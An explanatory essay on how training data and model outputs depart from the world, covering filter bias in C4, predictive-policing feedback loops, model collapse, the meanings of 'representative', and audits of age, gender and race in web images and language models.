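Dodge and colleagues used a program trained on tweets and census data to label each document with its most likely dialect of English. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned. The chance of surviving this step was therefore 0.58 for African American English and 0.94 for White-aligned English, so the blocklist lowered the ratio of African American English documents to White-aligned ones by 38%.

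Even so, the blocklist explains little of how rare African American English is in C4. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used the same program and found the dialect in 0.11% of documents before the blocklist and 0.07% after. Most of the scarcity therefore comes from earlier stages, including who writes web pages and how. The paper calls the dialect underrepresented relative to US demographics, but many African Americans do not speak it and those who do may write standard English online, so nobody knows what its share would be in a faithful sample of American English.

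The labels are also unreliable. Three native speakers checked a sample of C4 documents that the program had labelled African American English. They found features of the variety in 45% of the documents to which the program gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave 90% or more. Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The 42% removal rate therefore applies to documents the program labels African American English, and the rate for genuine examples could be higher or lower.

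The blocklist also removed documents about particular subjects. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identities they searched for, mentions of sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed. Most documents in a sample of the removals were offensive or sexual, as intended, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not. These harmless documents included discussions of same-sex marriage, which a model has few other ways to learn about.

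### Choosing text by resemblance

Newer collections rely more on quality classifiers. Developers pick some text they consider good, train a small model to tell it from ordinary web pages, and keep the pages that resemble it, so their choice of good text determines which pages the collection includes. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), the classifier for the DCLM collection learned from sample instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Another collection, FineWeb-Edu, favours educational material. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on exam-style tests than models trained on DCLM, but worse on two tests of common sense.

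In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on samples from Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of well-known men and women each removed. The C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Three classifiers meant to detect toxic language also removed more mentions of women, though always less than 1%. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters against harmful content systematically make women more underrepresented.

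The blocklist did lower women's share of all mentions in Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, but only from 21.5% to 21.2%. A quality classifier that used pages shared on Reddit as its model of good text removed 33% of the mentions of women and 44% of those of men, which raised women's share to 24.7%. Stranisci and Hardmeier set this result aside because quality filters are poor at removing harmful text, and the Reddit-based one kept 69% of the sentences that other filters had flagged. But removals affect who remains in the data whatever the reason for them, and the quality filter changed the proportions about ten times as much as the blocklist.

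Earlier work counted only people whom it could match to Wikipedia, and those people are a poor guide to how filters treat everyone else. The most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of four such filters and three safety models, also searches for words for nationalities and gender identities, so it can cover people who have no Wikipedia page.

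The results for dialect are more consistent. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on equal numbers of documents labelled African American English and White Mainstream English. Thirteen gave the African American English documents lower average scores, making them more likely to be removed. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia among their examples of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains hardly any African American English. The number of documents removed depends on where a developer sets the cutoff, so average scores alone don't show how many are lost.

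Deas and colleagues examined 12 collections and found that the share of documents containing African American Language ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering. Filtering may not account for all of that 200-fold range, because the collections also differ in their sources, which the researchers suspect matter more. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural African American speech than song lyrics and tweets, but such transcripts are scarce online.

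### Patrols that write their own evidence

Filters only remove records, but decisions can also add them, and the additions may confirm whatever the decision assumed. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), explains how this happens with software that forecasts crime. Police record more of the crime in places they patrol heavily. A model trained on those records forecasts more crime there, so the police send more patrols, and the crimes those patrols find go into the next round of training data.

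Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this with records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They used an algorithm that the developers of PredPol, a commercial forecasting system, had published. As Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, describes it, the algorithm divides a city into squares 150 metres wide and gives each one a rate of crime:

rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θω × e^(−ω × time since the crime).

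Here μ is the square's usual level of crime, θ sets how much each past crime adds, and ω sets how quickly that addition fades. All three are estimated from recorded crimes.

Lum and Isaac estimated where drug users lived from a national health survey and census data. The estimated users were spread across the city, but the police records were concentrated in West Oakland and Fruitvale, where residents are mostly non-white and poor. The algorithm picked squares mostly in the same areas as the records. It would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents.

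So far, the algorithm had copied a skew. To test whether it would also enlarge one, Lum and Isaac reran the simulation with a 20% chance that patrols would discover extra crime in a targeted square. The algorithm's forecast for those squares then rose steadily relative to the rest of the city.

The Markup (2021) notes that the study used no actual PredPol predictions, and PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. Isaac replies that the study needed a crime with an outside estimate from a health survey, and cites emails in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the company's forecasts. Another objection is that people don't always use drugs at home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* answers that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home, and adds that the loop appears wherever the drug users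 live. This is right, but the size of the loop depends on the 20%, which was assumed, not measured.

### Sixty and forty

Suppose areas A and B have equal crime, but the record lists 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. If the police patrol only the area with more recorded crimes, and record only the crimes they discover on patrol, the next 100 recorded crimes will all be in A. The record then lists 160 crimes in A and 40 in B, so A's share has risen from 60% to 80%. That share approaches 100% if the police continue this way.

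The table shows the results of changing two of these assumptions. When residents report crimes, their reports make up half of the new entries and are split equally between the areas. The figures for proportional patrols are averages.

| Where patrols go | Source of new entries | Record after 100 new entries | A's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to the larger record | Patrols | 160 to 40 | 100% |
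| In proportion to the record | Patrols | 120 to 80 | About 60% |
| Only to the larger record | Patrols and residents | 135 to 65 | 75% |
| In proportion to the record | Patrols and residents | 115 to 85 | 50% |

Sending every patrol to one area enlarges the skew, while dividing patrols in proportion preserves it. Resident reports limit the skew in the first case and eventually remove it in the second. All four rows assume that old records never expire, that patrols do not deter crime, and that sending more patrols to the same place always finds more crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* assumes instead that each officer has a 50% chance of detecting a given crime nearby. One officer then finds half of the crimes, two find 75% and three find 87.5%, so each additional officer in a neighbourhood adds less to the record.

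### The urn

The case in the second row of the table is an old problem in probability. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents the record as an urn with 60 red balls for area A and 40 black balls for area B. Each day somebody draws a ball at random, and a patrol goes to the matching area. If the patrol discovers a crime, the ball goes back in the urn with another of the same colour.

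If the areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting numbers. With 60 red balls and 40 others at the start, the share averages 60% and usually settles between 50% and 70%. With 6 and 4, the average is the same but the range is far wider, because each early draw changes the share more. In either case, the police never learn that the crime rates are equal, however long they patrol.

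Unequal crime rates have a more drastic effect. If p is A's current share of the balls, and a patrol discovers a crime with probability a in A and b in B, the chance that the next new ball is red is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

When a is larger than b, this chance is always larger than p, so A's share tends to grow. A has more crime and also receives more patrols to find it, so the difference enters the record twice. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates are 10% and 11%, all the patrols eventually go to the area with 11%. Here the loop enlarges a small real difference, even if the first records were accurate.

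Ensign and colleagues then used two areas of Oakland where the estimated rates of drug use would justify sending 57% of patrols to the first. When only crimes discovered by patrols counted, all the patrols ended up there. When residents' reports counted as much as discoveries, the researchers' formula gives a long-run share of about 60%. They emphasize that reports cannot entirely remove the error, but in this example the reports remove most of it.

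This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate. In the invented city with two districts, victims in A reported twice as often as victims in B. If those reports made up half of the record and patrols followed the record in proportion, A's share of the record would settle at two thirds, the same error as in the reports. Policing can also affect how much people report. Isaac cites one study in which a 10% larger police force was associated with a 1.5% rise in the reporting rate for household thefts, and another that attributed a loss of 22,200 emergency calls from minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee to the police beating of Frank Jude. Heavier policing could therefore raise or lower the number of reports, and the urn model leaves out both effects.

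Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the record for where the police sent patrols. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police would keep only 10% of the crimes that patrols discover in A and 90% of those in B. Since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, equal crime then adds equally to both records. In simulations, this brought the urn to the correct shares and PredPol's algorithm close to them. But it doesn't help in the original case of 60 and 40, where B receives no patrols and so has no discoveries to keep.

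### Loops outside the simulation

Changes in enforcement can transform a record. Isaac cites New York arrests for public marijuana possession, which rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police adopted a strategy of pursuing minor offences. Public marijuana use is very unlikely to have grown twentyfold, so a model trained on the later records would have learned mostly about the police strategy.

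There is less evidence that forecasting software makes the problem worse. The Baltimore simulation compared PredPol's algorithm over 300 days with two versions of ordinary hot-spot mapping, which sends officers where past crimes are densest. All three developed feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm was on average the least biased and the most accurate, but its bias grew faster, so the ranking might change over a longer period. In some runs, the bias sent more police to White neighbourhoods. A loop sends police to wherever the most crime is already recorded, so the neighbourhoods it affects can differ from one city to another.

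The Baltimore paper also describes a randomized trial in Los Angeles, in which human analysts chose the patrol areas on some days and PredPol's algorithm on others. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. That is reassuring about replacing analysts with software, but the analysts may have been following the same skewed records, and the trial did not examine how patrols became concentrated over long periods. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that year, and Oakland banned it in 2021. There are now fewer places to study its long-term effects on patrols.

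Lending can produce a loop too, because a bank that wrongly considers a group risky refuses loans to its members and never finds out it was wrong. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* explores lending more often when the model is unsure, to learn from the results. This can break the loop, but it adds some randomness to who gets a loan, which the paper warns may be unlawful or seem unfair to applicants.

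### Copying a skew and enlarging it

A model can also enlarge a skew without a feedback loop. Parametric Press' *The Myth of the Impartial Machine* (2019) gives the example of ten pictures of people cooking, eight of women and two of men. A model that tries to tell women from men and is right 70% of the time makes three mistakes, while a model that always answers "woman" makes two. Training that rewards accuracy alone therefore favours the second model, and an 80% majority in the data becomes 100% in the output.

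This happens only when the pictures don't contain enough information for the model to tell men from women reliably. If it could do so 95% of the time, always answering "woman" would be less accurate. The skew also grows because the model has to pick the more likely answer. If it could instead output an 80% probability that the person is a woman, it would reproduce the skew without enlarging it.

Language models can exaggerate the proportions in their training data. Suppose writers use one name for a tree 80% of the time and another name 20% of the time. A model that has learned these proportions will reproduce them if it picks words at random according to their probabilities. But developers and users often lower a setting called temperature, which makes likely words more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The more common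 name then appears 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, of the time. If another model learned only from that output and wrote at the same temperature, it would use the more common name 99.6% of the time.

### Models that learn from models

Machine-made text was in training data well before chatbots were popular. The website that supplied the most text to C4 was Google's patent search, which translates foreign patents into English by machine. Dodge and colleagues found that up to just over a tenth of the patents there may be translations. When Deas and colleagues checked C4, native speakers thought that 51% of the texts with features of African American English were probably not written by a native speaker, and that 70% of those were not written by a human.

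Developers also generate training text on purpose, especially for languages with little text online. *BhashaKritika* (2025) describes a collection of model-written text in Indian languages, generated partly using web documents as context. Its filters flagged 3.4% of the text as low quality. The Hindi stories scored 1.58 for gender bias on a word-association measure with a maximum of 2, so text can pass quality checks and still be heavily biased.

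Estimates of how much of the whole web is AI-generated depend on software that tries to detect machine-written text. The marketing firm Graphite, in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), applied such a detector to 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and classed about half of the recent ones as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and the AI-generated share is much higher among new articles than across all web text, most of which is older. Developers' filters also change the proportion before training.

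In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on the first one's output, and so on. The text got worse with each generation. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers call this process model collapse, and rare things disappear first in it.

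Chance alone can remove rare facts from the record. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and a model reproduces that rate perfectly. If the next model trains on 1,000 documents generated by the first, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. If that happens, later models cannot recover the fact because they have no source for it.

The experiment's main condition replaced all the human text at every generation, which developers have little reason to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data, the decline was much smaller. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested both replacing the old data and adding to it. The models' errors grew when new output replaced the old data, but keeping all the earlier data alongside the new output prevented this.

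A simple case shows why keeping old documents limits the error. Suppose each generation estimates an average from n documents, with an expected squared chance error of s. If each generation's documents replace the last, the expected squared error reaches 10s after ten generations. If the old documents stay, the tenth batch is a tenth of the data, so its error moves the average a tenth as far and adds only s/100 to the total. That total, s × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), never exceeds 1.65s, however many generations follow.

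This reply addresses only chance errors and is weaker against systematic ones, such as those from a low sampling temperature. If half of each generation's training text is still human writing, the more common name for the tree rises from 80% to about 89% of the training text and stays there. If model output accumulates until human writing is a small fraction of the text, that share keeps climbing towards 100%, though more slowly than if model output replaced the human text. And if the human writers were wrong about how common something is, keeping their text preserves that error.

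## Measuring the gap against an outside reference

Researchers cannot tell from a dataset alone how far it departs from the world, so they need a second source that they trust more, such as the official counts of vaccine doses and deaths in the earlier examples. Before comparing the two, they have to decide what the dataset should match. The usual answer is that it should be "representative", but people use that word in several ways.

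### Six meanings of "representative"

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller sorted out the word's uses in four papers from 1979 and 1980. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, list the six they found:

1. Praise for the data, with no reason given.
2. The absence of selective forces, so that nothing made some cases likelier than others to get in.
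3. A miniature of the population, in which every group has its true share.
4. A typical or ideal case, such as an "average" family.
5. Coverage, meaning that every kind of case appears, in whatever proportions.
6. A placeholder for a sampling method that the writer goes on to describe.

Data can be representative in one sense and not in another. The United States Senate covers every state, with two members from each, but it doesn't reflect how the population is distributed, since California has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming.

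Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard checked which senses of "representative" researchers had in mind in 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two leading conferences in 2021. The coverage sense appeared in 61% of the papers at one conference and 84% at the other, while the miniature sense appeared in 14% and 31%. Twelve papers called their data representative without justification. One of them described passages from Wikipedia as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

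The older aim is for a sample to be a miniature of its population. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces this idea to the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer, who proposed in 1895 that governments could survey part of a population instead of all of it. Kiaer compared a sample to a small barrel with the same contents as a large one. If the sample matched the population wherever people had checked, they could trust it for the rest.

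Chasalow and Levy call this hope the "universal representativeness ideal" and explain why no sample can meet it. A sample would have to match the population on every characteristic and every combination of characteristics. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics already give more than a million combinations, so a sample of 100,000 people cannot include one person of each kind. A claim that data are representative therefore means little until someone specifies which characteristics it covers.

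Random sampling offers a way around the problem. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the method of sampling instead of the sample. Any one random sample may differ from the population, but random selection does not systematically favor particular characteristics, including those that nobody thought to check. Text and images from the web lack this assurance, so a web dataset's match with the census on age gives little reason to expect a match on income.

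The choice of characteristics can also hide an exclusion. Chasalow and Levy describe *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, whose researchers wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". The researchers deliberately picked one with few Black or foreign-born residents and left the Black residents out of their results. One table reports how many schoolchildren agreed that the white race was the best on earth, with a footnote that it includes no answers from Black pupils. Newspapers still treated the book as a portrait of America.

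### Matching proportions or covering every kind

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested what a developer gains and loses by choosing a sample that covers the variety in a population over one that matches its proportions. They used US Census Bureau survey records of 195,665 working Californians and a simple model that predicts income from age, education, race and six other characteristics. They trained one version of the model on four fifths of the records and the others on samples a fifth of that size, then used every version to predict the incomes of the people in the remaining fifth of the records.

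The first sample kept the population's proportions of age, sex and race. The second favoured people who resembled few others in the data, and the third favoured sets of people who differed from one another. The table gives the racial diversity of each sample, measured by entropy, which is minus the sum of s × ln s, where s is each group's share of the sample. Entropy is 0 if everybody belongs to one group and reaches 2.20 if all nine of the survey's racial categories are equally common.

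| Training data | Racial diversity | Average squared error | Gap between predictions for White and Native American people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training records | – | 0.791 | 0.229 |
| Miniature | 1.18 | 0.792 | 0.240 |
| Coverage, favouring people with few neighbours | 1.82 | 0.832 | 0.164 |
| Coverage, favouring varied sets | 1.94 | 0.799 | 0.214 |

The model trained on the miniature predicted almost exactly as well as the one trained on the full data. Training on the first coverage sample increased the error by about 5% and reduced the gap by more than a quarter. Native Americans make up 0.9% of these Californians, so the miniature included only about 280 of them.

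A smaller gap in predictions is not necessarily an improvement, because if the two groups' incomes differ, even a perfect model will predict different incomes for them. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also used a measure that takes people's actual incomes into account. The first coverage sample did best on that measure too, although all the values were close to zero. The test involved one simple model and one state, so the sizes of these effects may differ in other systems.

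A survey can get some of the benefits of both. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention a national health survey in which researchers interviewed extra Black, Hispanic and young adults to have enough people in each group to study. The researchers then weighted the responses to restore the true proportions.

A model trained on data that mirrors the population exactly can still do badly on a small group, however large the dataset is. More data would make a model more reliable for Suresh and Guttag's 5% minority, but it would not remove the error that arises when the model has no information to tell the minority from the majority. Suppose the right output is 20 for the minority and 10 for everyone else. The single number with the lowest average squared error is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 20, or 10.5, which is wrong by 0.5 for the majority and by 9.5 for the minority.

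A sample with equal numbers from each group would move the output to 15, which is wrong by 5 for everyone. Changing the coverage then only shifts the error from one group to the other. To remove the error, the developer has to give the model information that distinguishes the groups.

### What European law will require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the data used to train and test "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and lending, to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These requirements depend on the system's purpose and on the people and places it will be used for. A company selling a hiring tool in Portugal would therefore have to consider whether its data represents job applicants there, rather than the world's population.

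Article 10 does not set a number for "sufficiently" or specify whether the data should be a miniature of the population or include enough people from each group. It does require suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. That gives some support to coverage of each group, because data can match a population overall and still contain too few members of a group for the system to work for them.

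As of December 2026, companies do not yet have to comply with Article 10 of the EU's AI Act. The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 10 is in section 2.

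The same amendment may make compliance easier to check. To compare a dataset's ethnic make-up with a census, a developer needs to know the ethnicity of the people in the dataset, but European privacy law restricts the use of such information. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

### From a population to a number

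Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the images that a search engine returns for some occupation give a fair picture of the people in it. The comparison takes five steps:

1. Name the target population, with a place and a date. Everyone who worked in the occupation in the United States in 2025 is one choice.
2. Find reference data about that population, such as an official labour survey.
3. Make the categories match. A search for "engineer" may return train drivers, whom the labour survey counts separately.
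4. Compute the distance between the two sets of proportions.
5. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices of population, reference and categories, and see whether the conclusion survives.

For the fourth step, let W(z) again be the share of kind z in the world, as estimated from the reference, and D(z) its share in the data. Four measures are common:

- The difference is D(z) − W(z).
- The ratio is D(z) / W(z).
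- Total variation distance is half the sum, over all kinds z, of the size of D(z) − W(z), ignoring the sign.
- Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the sum over all z of D(z) × ln(D(z) / W(z)). Its unit is the nat.

Say that women hold 30% of the jobs and appear in 15% of the images. The difference is −15 percentage points and the ratio is 0.5. The total variation distance is half of 0.15 + 0.15, or 0.15, which is also the smallest share of the images that the analyst would have to replace to get the proportions right. The KL divergence is

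0.15 × ln(0.15/0.30) + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.70) = −0.104 + 0.165 = 0.061 nats.

KL measures how quickly evidence would build up against the claim that the images reflect the occupation. Each randomly drawn image typically multiplies the odds against that claim by e^0.061, or about 1.06, so 50 images typically multiply them by about 20.

The measures rank mismatches differently, as these invented groups show.

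| Share in the world | Share in the data | Difference | Ratio | Total variation | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | −15 points | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.061 |
| 65% | 50% | −15 points | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.047 |
| 2% | 1% | −1 point | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 2% | 0% | −2 points | 0 | 0.02 | 0.020 |

Total variation and KL barely change when half of a small group, or even all of it, is missing from the data. Anyone who cares about coverage should therefore also look at the ratio for each group. Swapping W and D in the KL formula helps too. The swapped value is similar for the occupation, at 0.072 nats, but infinite for the group missing entirely from the data. Suresh and Guttag define selection bias with a divergence of the data from the world, the order that gives 0.061 nats for the occupation.

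Total variation also works poorly for quantities with a natural order, such as age, because it treats a 30-year-old recorded as 31 the same as one recorded as 70. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend the Wasserstein or "earth mover" distance, which measures the work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if it were a pile of soil. If a dataset records everybody as one year younger than they are, this distance is one year.

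Comparing each characteristic separately can miss a mismatch in how they combine. For example, a workforce might be half women and half over 40, with age and gender unrelated. A collection of images might also be half women and half over 40, but with all the women 40 or under and all the men over 40. The distance is zero for gender and zero for age, but 0.5 over the four combinations of the two.

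Chance also inflates total variation and KL divergence, because neither can be negative. A random sample of 100 people from an occupation that is 30% women would typically show a total variation distance of about 0.04. An analyst should compare the result with what chance alone would produce before calling it a bias.

### Women look younger online

The invented collection of young women and older men exaggerates a real pattern in online media. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women looked younger than men in every source. Age suits this kind of study because it has a true value, unlike a contested quantity such as health need.

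In the largest part of the study, the researchers collected the top 100 Google image results for each of 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour". They repeated most searches with "female" or "male" added. They hired 6,392 people to judge the faces, with three people assigned to each face and seven age bands ranging from 0–11 to 75 and over. In a separate test on faces of known age, these judges were accurate and showed no bias by gender.

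| Images | Source of ages | How much younger women were |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 3,434 kinds of people | Human judges | 0.37 of an age band |
| Wikipedia, 1,251 kinds of people | Human judges | 0.71 of an age band |
| Celebrities on IMDb | Birth dates and photo dates | 6.5 years |
| Celebrities on Google | Birth dates and photo dates | 5.4 years |
| Celebrities on Wikipedia | Birth dates and photo dates | 3.3 years |
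| UTK, a set of web faces for training software | Software | 5.1 years |

The celebrity figures rule out the possibility that women only looked younger to the judges because of make-up or image filters. But they cover only famous performers. If film studios drop actresses at an earlier age than actors, IMDb may show those performers accurately, and the injustice is in the industry. Guilbeault and colleagues think hiring in entertainment probably explains much of this gap. The pictures are a distorted record only if someone uses them to learn about working people in general.

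For working people, the reference is official US data. Across more than 500 occupations, the share of women did not correlate significantly with workers' median age in any year from 2011 to 2023. The researchers also matched 867 of their words to official occupations to compare age gaps. In sales, women were older than men in each year they checked, but men looked older in the images. The same reversal appeared in production and in services. In management, the age gap in favor of older men was larger in the images than in the official figures for any year.

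This comparison has an important weakness because the government published ages by gender for only five broad industries. Nobody could therefore check whether the images of accountants, for example, match real accountants. Guilbeault and colleagues averaged the images over the occupations in each industry, whereas official figures count workers, so a large occupation influences those figures more than a small one.

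That difference could reverse a gap without a single misleading image. Suppose an industry has two occupations of different ages:

| | Women's average age | Men's average age | Share of the industry's women | Share of its men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger occupation | 28 | 32 | 20% | 80% |
| Older occupation | 48 | 52 | 80% | 20% |

Accurate images of each occupation would show men four years older than women. But the average woman in the industry is 44 and the average man is 36, because most of the women work in the occupation with older workers. An analyst who compared the images with the industry figures would wrongly conclude that the images had reversed the age gap.

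The lack of correlation is some evidence against this explanation. If women were generally concentrated in older occupations, those occupations would have larger shares of women, but across the whole workforce they don't. Women could still be concentrated in older occupations within a single industry, so the overall finding, that women are linked with youth in images but not in the American workforce, is firmer than the result for any one industry.

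The paper also reports that the gap is widest for high-status, well-paid work. The correlations are statistically significant but very weak (0.08 for status and 0.11 for earnings), so status explains only about 1% of the variation between occupations.

### From images to language models and beliefs

Guilbeault and colleagues looked for the same link in text. Language models represent words and sentences as long lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. The researchers placed each of the 3,495 kinds of people on a scale from female to male, according to whether GPT-2's numbers for it were closer to those for sentences like "she is a girl" or "he is a boy". They built a scale from young to old in the same way. Words that were more male on the first scale tended to be older on the second, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other models, including GPT-4, had the same tendency.

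These scales have no units, so the result can't be converted into years and subtracted from an official figure. Many of the words are not occupations, and some, such as "chairman of the board", suggest a gender by themselves. The nearest equivalent in the workforce is the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and its median age, which was −0.05 in 2023. Even with these differences, 0.87 is hard to explain as an accurate picture of who does which job.

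An experiment then tested whether seeing online images changes what people believe. The researchers recruited a sample of Americans matched to the population on age, sex and ethnicity, and 459 finished the task. One group searched Google for images of 22 occupations and uploaded one for each. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples. Both groups estimated the average age of people in the occupations.

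People who had uploaded a picture of a woman guessed an age 5.5 years lower than people who had uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation. This figure overstates the effect of searching, because participants were randomly assigned to search for occupations but chose their own pictures. Someone who already thought of an occupation as young and female may have been more likely to pick a picture of a young woman. In the control group, people who believed that mostly women do a job also guessed a lower age, by 2.2 years. Searching widened that gap by 0.8 years, which is a better estimate of the images' effect.

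In the last test, ChatGPT, running OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini model in June 2024, wrote 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under men's and women's names. The names were equally popular and suggested similar ages. The applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 fewer years of experience. ChatGPT then scored these and several thousand other résumés from 1 to 100 and gave older applicants higher scores, especially older men.

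The effect on scores was small. With occupation and name held constant, each extra year of age raised the score by about 0.04 points, so 20 years added less than one point out of 100. The increase per year was about 0.04 points larger for men than for women. Differences of this size could still reorder applicants whose scores are nearly equal. Young women scored higher than young men, so the differences did not all favour men.

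### An audit without a census

LAION-5B is a public collection of more than five billion captioned web images. In *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar audited the faces in it. They drew about a million web addresses at random from its English part, LAION-2B, and its multilingual part. Of the images, 46% were still available, and these contained 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. Two programs, FairFace and DeepFace, estimated each person's age, gender and race.

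In both programs' results, men outnumbered women, people aged 20 to 39 were the most common, and White people made up 50% to 60% of the faces. Both also showed more young women and older men than there would be if age and gender were unrelated. This agrees with the study of ages online, although the two audits used different images and methods.

The two programs gave different estimates of the imbalance. FairFace classed 57% to 61% of the faces as male, while DeepFace classed more than 70% as male. The audit's margin of error of half a percentage point covers only sampling error. In earlier tests on other images, FairFace had identified gender correctly 94% of the time and DeepFace 97%. At those accuracies, their classifications could differ on at most 9% of the faces. Their estimates for the English images differed by more than that, so at least one program must have been less accurate on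 LAION than in its earlier tests.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compare the racial shares with an even split among six groups, or about 16% each. An even split is a possible standard for coverage, but no real population is divided that way. White people's share of 50% to 60% in LAION-5B is a heavy overrepresentation if the target population is the world, but about right if it is the United States, where they made up roughly 58% of residents in 2020. The researchers acknowledge that they treat balance as desirable and that no single mix is best for every use.

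The gender result depends less on this choice, because men make up about half of almost any national population. But if the intended population were, for example, the people who appear in news photographs, a large male majority might be accurate.

### Judgements compared with earnings

The same method can test a model's judgements as well as its training data. In *Picturing Perceptions*, Khanna, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a toolkit called PictoPercept and used it to ask 283 American adults and OpenAI's GPT-5 which of two people pictured was more likely to earn more. The faces were of men and women from four ethnic groups, and each pair was matched for age and attractiveness. The researchers compared the answers with official US figures for median weekly earnings.

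Two scores compare each answer pattern with different references. The "ideal-based" score assumes that every group earns the same, so an unbiased judge should pick each group half the time. The "reality-based" score uses the earnings figures. A judge who chose at random would look perfect on the first score and biased on the second, because the groups' actual earnings differ.

By the reality-based score, people underestimated Asian Americans' earnings and overestimated those of Latino and White men. GPT-5 underestimated most groups of women and overestimated most groups of men. Only the directions of these results are usable, because the paper reports a score of 1.042 for GPT-5 on Latino men, and the score is one proportion minus another, so it can't exceed 1.

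The benchmark can also count accurate knowledge as bias. To compare two groups, Khanna and colleagues divide the first group's median earnings by the sum of both groups' medians, and treat the result as the correct rate of choosing the first group. Asian men earn a median of $1,759 a week and Black women $942, so by this rule an unbiased judge should pick the Asian man 65% of the time. But a well-informed judge who knew only each person's group would pick the Asian man every time, because that choice is always more likely to be right. The toolkit would class that judge as biased.

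This flaw makes well-informed judges seem to overestimate the highest earners, so it can't explain why people underestimated Asian Americans, who earn the most, or overestimated Latino men, who rank sixth of the eight groups. It does weaken the paper's claim that GPT-5 is far more biased than people. The researchers ran GPT-5 100 times on each pair and kept only the majority answer. If GPT-5 chose one face in 60 of the 100 runs, it would count as always choosing that face, whereas the human scores were averages over many people who disagreed.

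### Comparing datasets with one another

When no outside reference exists, researchers can still compare datasets with each other. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a program to identify which of 12 well-known image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. In 2024 Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He repeated the test with a modern neural network and three much larger and more varied collections. Their program was right about 85% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and it stayed well above chance when they blurred the images or added noise.

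If all these collections were random samples of the same visual world, no program could do better than chance at identifying which collection a new image came from. At most one of them can be a representative sample of any given world, and perhaps none is.

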